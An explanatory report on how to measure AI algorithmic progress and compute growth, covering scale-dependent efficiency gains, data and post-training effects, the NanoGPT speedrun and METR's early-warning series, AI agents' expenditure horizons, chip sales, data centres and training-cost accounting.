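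Everything else they counted saved about 2.6-fold, so the total comes to roughly 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or 3,360 before rounding. Since savings multiply, the researchers compare them on a log scale:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

The 88% is a share of the reconstructed gains only, and Ho and colleagues' total is 6.5 times larger. Better data and untested innovations may explain the rest. Epoch AI also points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond them, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The Chinchilla calculation also assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.

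On the other hand, the share of scale-dependent gains could be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, give a twofold compute saving at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that estimate savings of 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ, but in both papers the saving grows with compute.

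### How the reference changes the rate

When gains depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress can be rapid even if nobody is inventing anything. In the hypothetical example below, architecture B needs a tenth of the compute of architecture A at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer uses B throughout. The only new idea is a trick introduced in year 3 that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at any scale.

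| Year | Training compute | Saving against A | Saving against B | Saving against A at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10× | 1× | 10× |
| 2 | 10<sup>23</sup> | 20× | 1× | 10× |
| 3 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 60× | 1.5× | 15× |
| 4 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 240× | 1.5× | 15× |

Efficiency measured against A doubles in the second year, triples in the third and quadruples in the fourth, which looks like steady acceleration. Measured against B, the developer makes progress only in the third year. The fourfold gain in the fourth year comes entirely from a bigger increase in compute, so an observer who used A as the reference would raise a false alarm.

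The real figures can differ just as much. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues calculate efficiency growth of 63% a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary Transformers. Using figures from an earlier version of that paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but about every 13 months at a constant 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Nearly all of the slower progress at constant compute came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

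### Whether small experiments can find the big gains

Researchers without large amounts of compute may never notice the most valuable innovations if these look unimpressive in small runs, which Josephson argues has usually been the case. Josephson's team reviewed past innovations and tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Three that work at any scale reduced the compute needed by a combined 3.5-fold. The team classed the Transformer as dependent on compute and cites savings of 10- to 50-fold from it at large scale. Josephson concludes that without growing compute, progress would be harder to sustain but wouldn't stop.

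The experiments give this argument only weak support. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* pointed out that the team tested only one compute-dependent innovation, multi-query attention, and checked whether it reduced loss. But multi-query attention is meant to make models cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues' results also complicate the argument, because the Transformer was already several times more efficient than the LSTM in tiny runs. A small test would have shown that the Transformer was promising but badly underestimated its eventual value. The same test could easily have missed the Chinchilla correction.

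Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. That seems plausible, but it only partly helps Josephson's case, because if mid-sized experiments are enough, a company whose compute stopped growing could still find many gains.

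In November 2026, Davidson argued in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the extent to which scale-dependent gains exaggerate the strength of a software feedback loop depends on how often someone measures the gains. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured saving is 3.3-fold.

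To remove the effect of extra compute, the company would train another model with its 2026 methods on only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match it, the saving at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements, whereas a comparison of a current model with an LSTM spans many years of compute growth. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, which would reduce the distortion further.

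Even a modest distortion can matter for the debate about feedback loops. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the rate of progress by about a quarter on a log scale. The same correction would cut the estimated returns to software research from 1.2 to about 0.9, below the level needed for progress to feed on itself. An early warning is less sensitive because it compares one period with another, and the distortion is about the same in both if compute grows at a steady rate. Davidson's conclusion also depends on a guess about what companies do, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

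### Better data and post-training

Much of what studies count as algorithmic progress may come from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI argues that their designs aren't different enough to make that believable. Training data changed far more, from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text and large amounts of synthetic data. Scale dependence could explain some of the gain, but Epoch AI thinks better data more likely explains recent improvements that came without much growth in training compute.

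*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their architectures and training setups are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs much better, which Millidge attributes to its data. Millidge also notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big AI companies as far as he could tell. He did not measure the effect of data, but proposes doing so by training old and new model recipes on both old and new data with the same compute.

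Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. They took one public recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed 12-fold, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it 3.7-fold. As in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the savings didn't multiply. Switching both cut compute about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold.

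That rate is well below the standard estimate of 3 times a year, partly because the models were too small to benefit from some innovations. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, which could matter a great deal. But their data gains may shrink at larger scales, because large models have more room to absorb junk and can benefit from the extra text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that data filtering stops helping once there is enough compute.

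Data can also count as "better" partly because it suits the test. In Patel and Han's experiment, The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than an older set of web pages, probably because little of it helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure internet forum posts from 2008. A sudden improvement in benchmark scores may therefore mean that developers have bought data for the skills being tested, while other skills have changed much less.

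*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides progress into finer categories. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Better data and techniques for handling longer texts also matter, but Byrnes can't quantify either. Reasoning and tool use change what models can do in ways that "efficiency" describes badly. The last category, optimisation for particular hardware, saves money but has a ceiling, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

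This last category creates a risk of double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and communication delays between them cut that figure to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips as extra compute would count the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that something like this explains a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that rate would compound to 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models, and Amodei may have meant only the recent rate.

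Byrnes checks the decomposition against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to the learning algorithm, 2.5 to optimisation and 8 to data. Only the algorithm and data improvements reduce the FLOP needed, so algorithmic progress in the usual sense accounts for a factor of 40, or about 1.7-fold a year. That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57, though Byrnes chose plausible factors rather than measuring them.

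Post-training probably explains part of the gap between these low figures and MIRI's high ones. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If ordinary progress raises efficiency 3-fold a year, a year that also includes this one-time gain would show a 30-fold increase, and the rate would then return to 3-fold. MIRI's benchmark scores include such gains, but its compute figures generally cover only pretraining. MIRI believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most of the models in its data. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, leaving it out will make models look more and more efficient.

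The benefit of reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. Epoch AI cites a 2025 paper by Khatri and colleagues in which better algorithms changed the slope of the training curves, so their advantage varied with compute. Forethought says no study gives a clear figure for the compute saved at each scale, but it expects the benefit to grow with scale. Small models' performance levels off far below that of large ones, and training has little to reward when a model almost never succeeds at a task.

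### Which estimate to use

| Question | Suitable estimate | Published figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How soon could a smaller developer match today's best models? | Catch-up rate | 16–60× a year, 2023–2025 | MIRI |
| How much did pretraining improve over many years? | Statistical fit to models from the whole period | About 3× a year, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues |
| How fast would pretraining improve without more compute? | Saving at a fixed compute budget | 1.57× a year, 2019–2025, at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | Patel and Han |
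| Is a leading developer's progress speeding up? | Its current methods against those of a few months ago, at equal compute | None | Method from Davidson |

Davidson's comparison is the best choice for an early warning because it uses a recent reference and keeps growth in compute from being counted as better methods. Only the developers can make this comparison, so a regulator would have to ask them for the saving at both the old and the new compute level, every quarter if possible.

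Outsiders can repeat Patel and Han's experiment each year with the newest public recipes and data. A run of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP takes about seven hours on a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 40% utilization. If the joint gain rose from 1.57-fold to about 2.5-fold a year, public pretraining methods would be improving twice as fast. The experiment would still miss any method that a company keeps secret or that helps only in large runs.

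## Checking public records of code and algorithm speed

Public contests and test logs can reveal a change in the pace of software progress within months, without any data from AI companies. The most useful ones fix both the goal and the hardware. If a program reaches the same goal on the same machine in half the time, better chips and bigger budgets can't be the reason. Observers therefore don't have to correct for compute, a step that makes estimates from frontier models so uncertain. But each contest covers one small problem, which may not resemble the work inside a leading AI company.

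### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest of these contests to real language-model training. Contestants race to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 chips until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. They may change the model's design, the optimiser and the code, but not the chips, the target loss or the dataset.

Timings vary between machines, so an entrant first reruns the code that holds the existing record. In one case METR describes, the record was 86.10 seconds, but the entrant's rerun took 86.74. The entrant's new code took 86.22 seconds, 0.52 less than the rerun, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58.

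Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to a review by METR (2026). Whitfill estimates that training has become about 707 times faster on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2 in 2019, which averages 2.5-fold a year over seven years. A speedup of about 23-fold came before the contest began.

The actual pace was uneven. Contestants cut the record to about three minutes by January 2025, made little progress until August, and have improved it regularly since September 2025. The early gains came mostly from known techniques. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to imported techniques, 3-fold to adapted ones and only 1.6-fold to new inventions. That makes 2024 a bad baseline, because almost any later year looks slow next to it. A fairer comparison for new records is the rate from January 2025 to April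 2026, when the time fell by 57%, equivalent to halving about once a year.

By April 2026, the official history credited AI systems with four records, each shared with a human. One system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, though recent human contributions were mostly similar. Together, the four cut training time by about 4%, based on the record times listed in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). By August, the number of records credited to AI systems had reached five. Contestants can also use AI without saying so, and METR thinks this might conceivably explain some of the faster progress after September 2025.

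In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach asked Claude to sort the records by type of innovation and estimate how many FLOP each one used. Changes to the model's architecture contributed most. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Faster code and better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold from 2024 to 2026, though the starting code was already highly optimised. Gundlach's rough comparison of training costs in 2019 and 2024 suggests that gains from code and chip use were a little over twofold between those years, with a large margin of error.

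Gundlach estimates that FLOP efficiency in the speedrun contest has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, close to the fixed-compute estimates from other small experiments. Some of this gain may not help outside the contest. The speedrun trend implies a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, compared with 2.85-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments. Gundlach suspects both that contestants partly tuned their methods to the benchmark and that the experiments missed some innovations. The contest's models are also too small to show gains that appear only at large scale.

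### METR's search for a break in January 2026

Progress in a single contest can stall or jump for reasons specific to that contest, so METR collected many data series. Its August 2026 note on the rate of discovery covers software vulnerabilities, mathematics and optimisation, and uses January 2026 as the candidate date for a trend break. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks.

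Reported vulnerabilities rose sharply. The last column below converts each partial count for 2026 to a yearly rate.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate against 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cURL (file transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8× |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× |

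AI's share of the increase is harder to establish. AI found at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 were credited even partly to AI. The number of flaws generally grew more slowly in the more serious categories. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of known flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited rose 10%. Attackers can exploit a flaw months after it is disclosed, so the gap may narrow.

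Mathematics probably accelerated too, but there is no good measure of its progress. Monthly preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though the count is a poor guide to their value. METR also checked established lists of open problems and found three that mathematicians had solved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list. The rise in solutions is clearer in the much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. But METR had to guess many solution dates from the years of the papers cited, and the rate had already jumped in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain.

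METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven optimisation series. The best-measured series tracks Stockfish, an open-source chess program. A third party plays each development version 20,000 times against the same older version, on one machine with one time limit. Stockfish gained about 675 points on the Elo rating scale between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year. A player with a 50-point advantage scores about 57% against the weaker player. With 20,000 games, the error is a few points, so a doubling to 100 points a year should be visible within months. The only change for which a language model is credited is a July 2026 patch that made the program 0.6% faster.

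Gurobi sells software for planning problems such as scheduling, and tests each yearly release on the same machine and problems. Its releases from 2022 to 2025 were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster than their predecessors. Together they made the software about 1.4 times as fast. Yearly releases are too infrequent to give early warning, and Gurobi measures the speed itself.

In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants race to train a program on a single A100 chip to classify small images with 94% accuracy. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but earlier contestants had made improvements of similar size. A later time of 1.828 seconds, set with Claude Fable, had no official recognition when METR wrote, and there were doubts about whether it followed the spirit of the rules.

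Every series except NanoGPT was flat or had too few data points. Nobody had beaten the Hutter Prize record for compressing a fixed chunk of Wikipedia since October 2023. Solutions to the problems in MIPLIB, a public library of planning problems, had improved fastest in 2019 and 2020. The best proven upper limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size had barely changed since 2010.

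### Results since August 2026

The evidence from mathematics is now much stronger. In November 2026, Claude and Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by METR, an employee who isn't a mathematician prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. The hypothesis is on three of the lists METR tracks, so this one proof adds to three series. AI has also overturned long-standing assumptions in theoretical computer science about how much time certain problems require.

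These results make it hard to argue that AI can't make important discoveries, but they are only indirect evidence of faster AI development. A computer can check a formal proof without training a model, whereas AI researchers often need expensive experiments to find out whether an idea works. Theorems about running time describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they may not speed up any program in use. Conversely, AI has found better methods for multiplying matrices of particular sizes without improving the general limit.

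The NanoGPT record was 79.7 seconds in early June 2026, according to a post by Wang (2026). By late October it had fallen to 39.9 seconds, halving in under five months instead of about a year. Most of that gain came from one submission that combined several changes. On 28 October, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, a sixfold improvement in one step and slightly more than all the records since January 2025 combined.

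Brunborg's method uses processors that were previously mostly idle during training. These processors build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that occur only one to five times in that text, including some from *Moby-Dick*, loss falls from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

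The 6.7-second run is a poor measure of how fast frontier training is improving. A small model trained for a few seconds has little chance to memorise rare phrases, so a lookup table helps it a lot. A frontier model trains on far more text and can store more of it, so it would probably gain much less. Gundlach had warned that data loading and other overheads would matter more as times got shorter, and recommended measuring FLOP and the amount of training text instead. An observer should note the break in the NanoGPT series, then check whether the new methods also work on larger models. METR's data for the other six series end in August 2026 or earlier, so NanoGPT alone can't show that optimisation is speeding up in general.

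### What AI agents achieve for the money

A record doesn't measure how much effort went into it. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. Unlike the time horizon, the expenditure horizon counts partial improvements and the cost of experiments.

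METR first estimated the cost of human progress on NanoGPT. Two leading contestants said that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 142 hours. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and got around 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The figure leaves out much of the background thinking and all the work behind published ideas that contestants borrowed.

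METR then had six AI models try to improve a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. Each run could cost up to about $10,000 over five days and had continuous use of 32 H100 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so each had an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

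Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5% by the end of its run. People would have achieved about 4% with $10,000. At $3,300, the agent and the people would both have gained about 1.3%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only around 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

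| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup wasted money on them but doubts that fixing this would change the horizons much. The test also leaves out people working with AI, who may do better than people or AI alone.

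Newer models are much stronger. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on a related contest to reduce the number of training steps, where entrants may change only the optimiser and a few settings. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also ran for almost nine days, compared with three for Opus 4.8. METR's horizons are therefore out of date for the best models. If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and there will be no horizon. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI R&D.

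### Why the optimisation records stayed flat

Low spending on optimisation could plausibly explain why its results differ from those for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing software flaws, while METR's runs cost around $10,000 each. But more money doesn't guarantee large gains. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 training runs using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. They cut the step count by 2%, from a human best of 2,990 to 2,930. At an assumed $3 an hour, the chips alone would have cost $42,000.

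The difficulty of the tasks probably matters more. A large program can contain thousands of separate flaws, and each one adds to the count. Contestants have worked on the same short NanoGPT program for two years, and many of the easy improvements are gone. METR's agents mostly made small changes to settings and then ran out of good ideas, which fits this explanation. The October records show that large improvements were still available to someone with a different enough approach.

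Secrecy can explain why public records show little progress in AI training, where companies have the strongest reason to keep their discoveries private. The improvements they announce show that they are doing this work. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%, and OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made generating text over 15% more efficient. METR's finding of faster progress inside Anthropic is also consistent with secrecy. Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with frontier language-model development, which could also hold back outside contestants. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the missing progress in Stockfish, since AI companies have little to gain from hiding a better chess program.

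Contamination and survivorship bias both tend to exaggerate what AI can do, which makes the flat record more surprising. When METR started agents from a 2024 NanoGPT record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", which it had evidently learned in training. METR discarded those runs and found no sign that the models knew of any records set after the March 2026 starting point. Survivorship bias arises because a leaderboard lists only the attempt that worked, not the hundreds that failed.

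AI companies can keep a speedup secret, so public records that show no speedup are weak evidence that the companies' progress is steady. Secrecy can't create a false speedup in those records, however. If the records for Stockfish, Gurobi and CIFAR-10 all began improving at twice their old rates, that would be much stronger evidence of a general acceleration in optimisation than another NanoGPT record.

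## Tracking compute supply, training cost and the price of AI output

Four data series track the AI industry's compute and its cost, and news reports often confuse them. Chip sales show how much computing power companies are adding. Training cost is what a developer spends to make one model. Hardware performance per dollar is how much computing power a buyer gets for each dollar. The price of a fixed capability is what a user pays for AI work of a given quality. These series can easily move in opposite directions. For example, better chips make each operation cheaper, but training runs still get more expensive if developers use many more operations.

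| Series | How researchers build it | Who publishes it | Timing relative to capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of chips sold | Chip revenue divided by chip prices, times each chip's speed | Epoch AI | Leads, by the time it takes to install chips and train on them |
| Cost of a training run | Chip-hours times the cost of a chip-hour | Developers, occasionally, and Epoch AI | Usually appears with the model or later |
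| Hardware performance per dollar | Computing power of the chips sold divided by spending on them | Epoch AI | Leads, but in jumps |
| Price of a fixed capability | Lowest price at which any model reaches a given score | Epoch AI and academic researchers | Lags the frontier, leads widespread use |

### Computing power of the chips sold

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. Nvidia, the largest seller, earned $115.3 billion from data centres in its 2025 fiscal year, including $102.3 billion from computing products. Its comments to investors roughly indicate how that revenue splits between types of chip. Dividing each type's revenue by an estimated price gives the number of chips. Epoch AI then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. One of Google's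 TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents matters because a simple count would miss much of the growth. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because more of them were powerful models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

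Growth in the computing power of chips sold worldwide has slowed since 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they could be due to chance or to a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

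Developers train on all the chips they have accumulated, and the growth of that stock responds slowly to changes in sales growth. Suppose buyers add 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. Sales growth drops from 6-fold to 2.5-fold in the third year and stays there. The stock rises from 7 units to 22 and then 59.5, so it grows 3.1-fold in the third year and 2.7-fold in the fourth. Actual capacity has followed roughly this pattern. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the latest yearly figure is 2.6-fold.

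Capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates this capacity by combining chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models in practice. An agent has to keep a long record of its work in the chip's memory, so the number of agents a chip can run depends on memory as well as arithmetic. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. Tracking only operations per second would therefore underestimate how much AI labour the new chips can supply.

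The sales estimates are fairly rough. For the last quarter of 2023, Epoch AI's central estimate of H100 sales is 422,000 chips, with a range from 356,000 to 501,000. Its figures for Huawei and Amazon are more speculative. These errors limit how soon a change in growth could be detected. If the doubling time for sales fell from nine months to six, quarterly growth would rise from 26% to 41%. After one quarter, sales would be only 12% above the old trend, well within the error. After three quarters, they would be 41% above it, which should be visible even in noisy data.

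World sales of AI chips are also a poor guide to how much compute any one developer has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about fourfold each year. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over time, but its figures are for electrical power, which only tripled each year. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier development, so leading developers can outgrow the total for a while by taking a larger share, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that their growth can continue only if the whole build-out accelerates, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

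### Data centres and spending commitments as early notice

Large data centres are hard to hide, and builders need permits, power and many months of construction before they switch on the chips. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate each site's capacity and when it will open. In August 2024, the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. The Colossus 1 site reached 100,000 in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 in June 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

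An outsider can use a site's capacity to estimate how large a training run it could support. Epoch AI estimates New Carlisle's capacity at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. If each performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and stays 40% busy for 100 days, the total is 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, almost five times the estimate for Grok 4. An observer who followed the construction could have known well in advance that a run of this size would become possible. Anthropic may not use the site that way, since the same chips can serve customers or run thousands of small experiments. A developer can also spread one training run across several sites, so the capacity of a single site doesn't limit the size of a run.

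Spending plans give notice even earlier, before construction is visible to satellites. They can be quite reliable over short periods. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the big cloud companies would make $155.1 billion in capital investments in the first quarter. The June issue of its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the actual figure at $156.1 billion, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before. But spending is only a rough measure of compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

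Long-term commitments are harder to interpret. Anthropic's November 2026 share-sale filing listed about $895 billion of committed spending, nearly all for compute, according to the daily news briefing *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, the commitments would last about 22 years, so the company must expect to spend much more each year, to spread the contracts over a long time, or both. The total is good evidence of Anthropic's plans, but without a schedule it doesn't show when the compute will arrive.

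Company finances can also give early warning of a slowdown. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter (summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*). After that, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same pace, which makes chip supply more sensitive to investors' views of AI. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic two months later concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

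### Hardware performance per dollar

More computing power can come from spending more or from getting more for each dollar. To separate the two, Epoch AI divides the combined speed of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ(speed × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

The totals cover 24 types of chip, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, based on a trend line through all twelve quarters, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Three years is a short series, so the estimate is sensitive to the method, and comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

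The performance per dollar of AI chips grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2025 delivered on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Spending rose 1.6-fold, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures. Together, these increases mean that buyers acquired 3.1 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, with better chips contributing somewhat more than higher spending.

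These jumps could cause false alarms. If an observer expects the 49% average every year, the year of a new chip generation looks like a sudden acceleration, and the year before it looks like a stall. Comparing whole generations avoids this, but provides a new data point only about every two years.

The series also relies on peak speeds from specification sheets, but real workloads run slower by amounts that depend on memory, networking and software. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay. Google and Amazon did not sell chips to outsiders for most of the period, so Epoch AI prices theirs at what the two companies pay their manufacturers. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value than they would be to a customer, so a shift towards them would raise the average even if no chip had improved.

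### What a training run costs

A published training cost can depend as much on the accounting method as on the engineering. The analyst first calculates chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, then multiplies them by a cost per chip-hour. That cost is commonly either the rental price a cloud company would charge or the amortised cost of the hardware. Amortising spreads the purchase price over the hardware's working life and charges the training run only for the hours it used.

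The amortised cost of the New Carlisle data centre is about $1.30 an hour per H100-equivalent, assuming the equipment lasts five years and never sits idle. Epoch AI puts the site's capital cost at $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, which comes to $1.14 an hour. Operating a data centre costs about $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt of capacity, which adds 16 cents an hour for New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts or so. Rental prices are usually higher because they have to cover the owner's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip. They also move with demand, as they did in early 2026, even when the chips cost no more to make.

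Neither method includes the cost of the research before the final run, when developers run many smaller experiments to decide on a design and some large runs fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research. Only a minority of that research spending went to the final training runs of models it released. The cost of a final run therefore indicates what it would cost to repeat a known recipe, which is far less than the cost of finding it.

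Many people confused these figures in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model. Commentators reported that R1 had cost less than $6 million and contrasted this with the billions that American companies were spending. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the biggest one-day loss of any company.

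The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it had built R1. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2, which gives $5.576 million. The report explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments. It also didn't cover the additional training that turned V3 into R1. The same training run produces very different numbers depending on the question:

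| Question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What would renting the chips cost? | 2.788 million hours × $2 | $5.6 million |
| How much of the chips' value did the run use up, over a five-year life? | 2.788 million hours × $30,000 / 43,800 hours | $1.9 million |
| What would buying the chips cost? | 2,048 chips × $30,000 | $61 million |
| What did it cost to develop the model? | Adds experiments, failed runs, data and staff | Not published |

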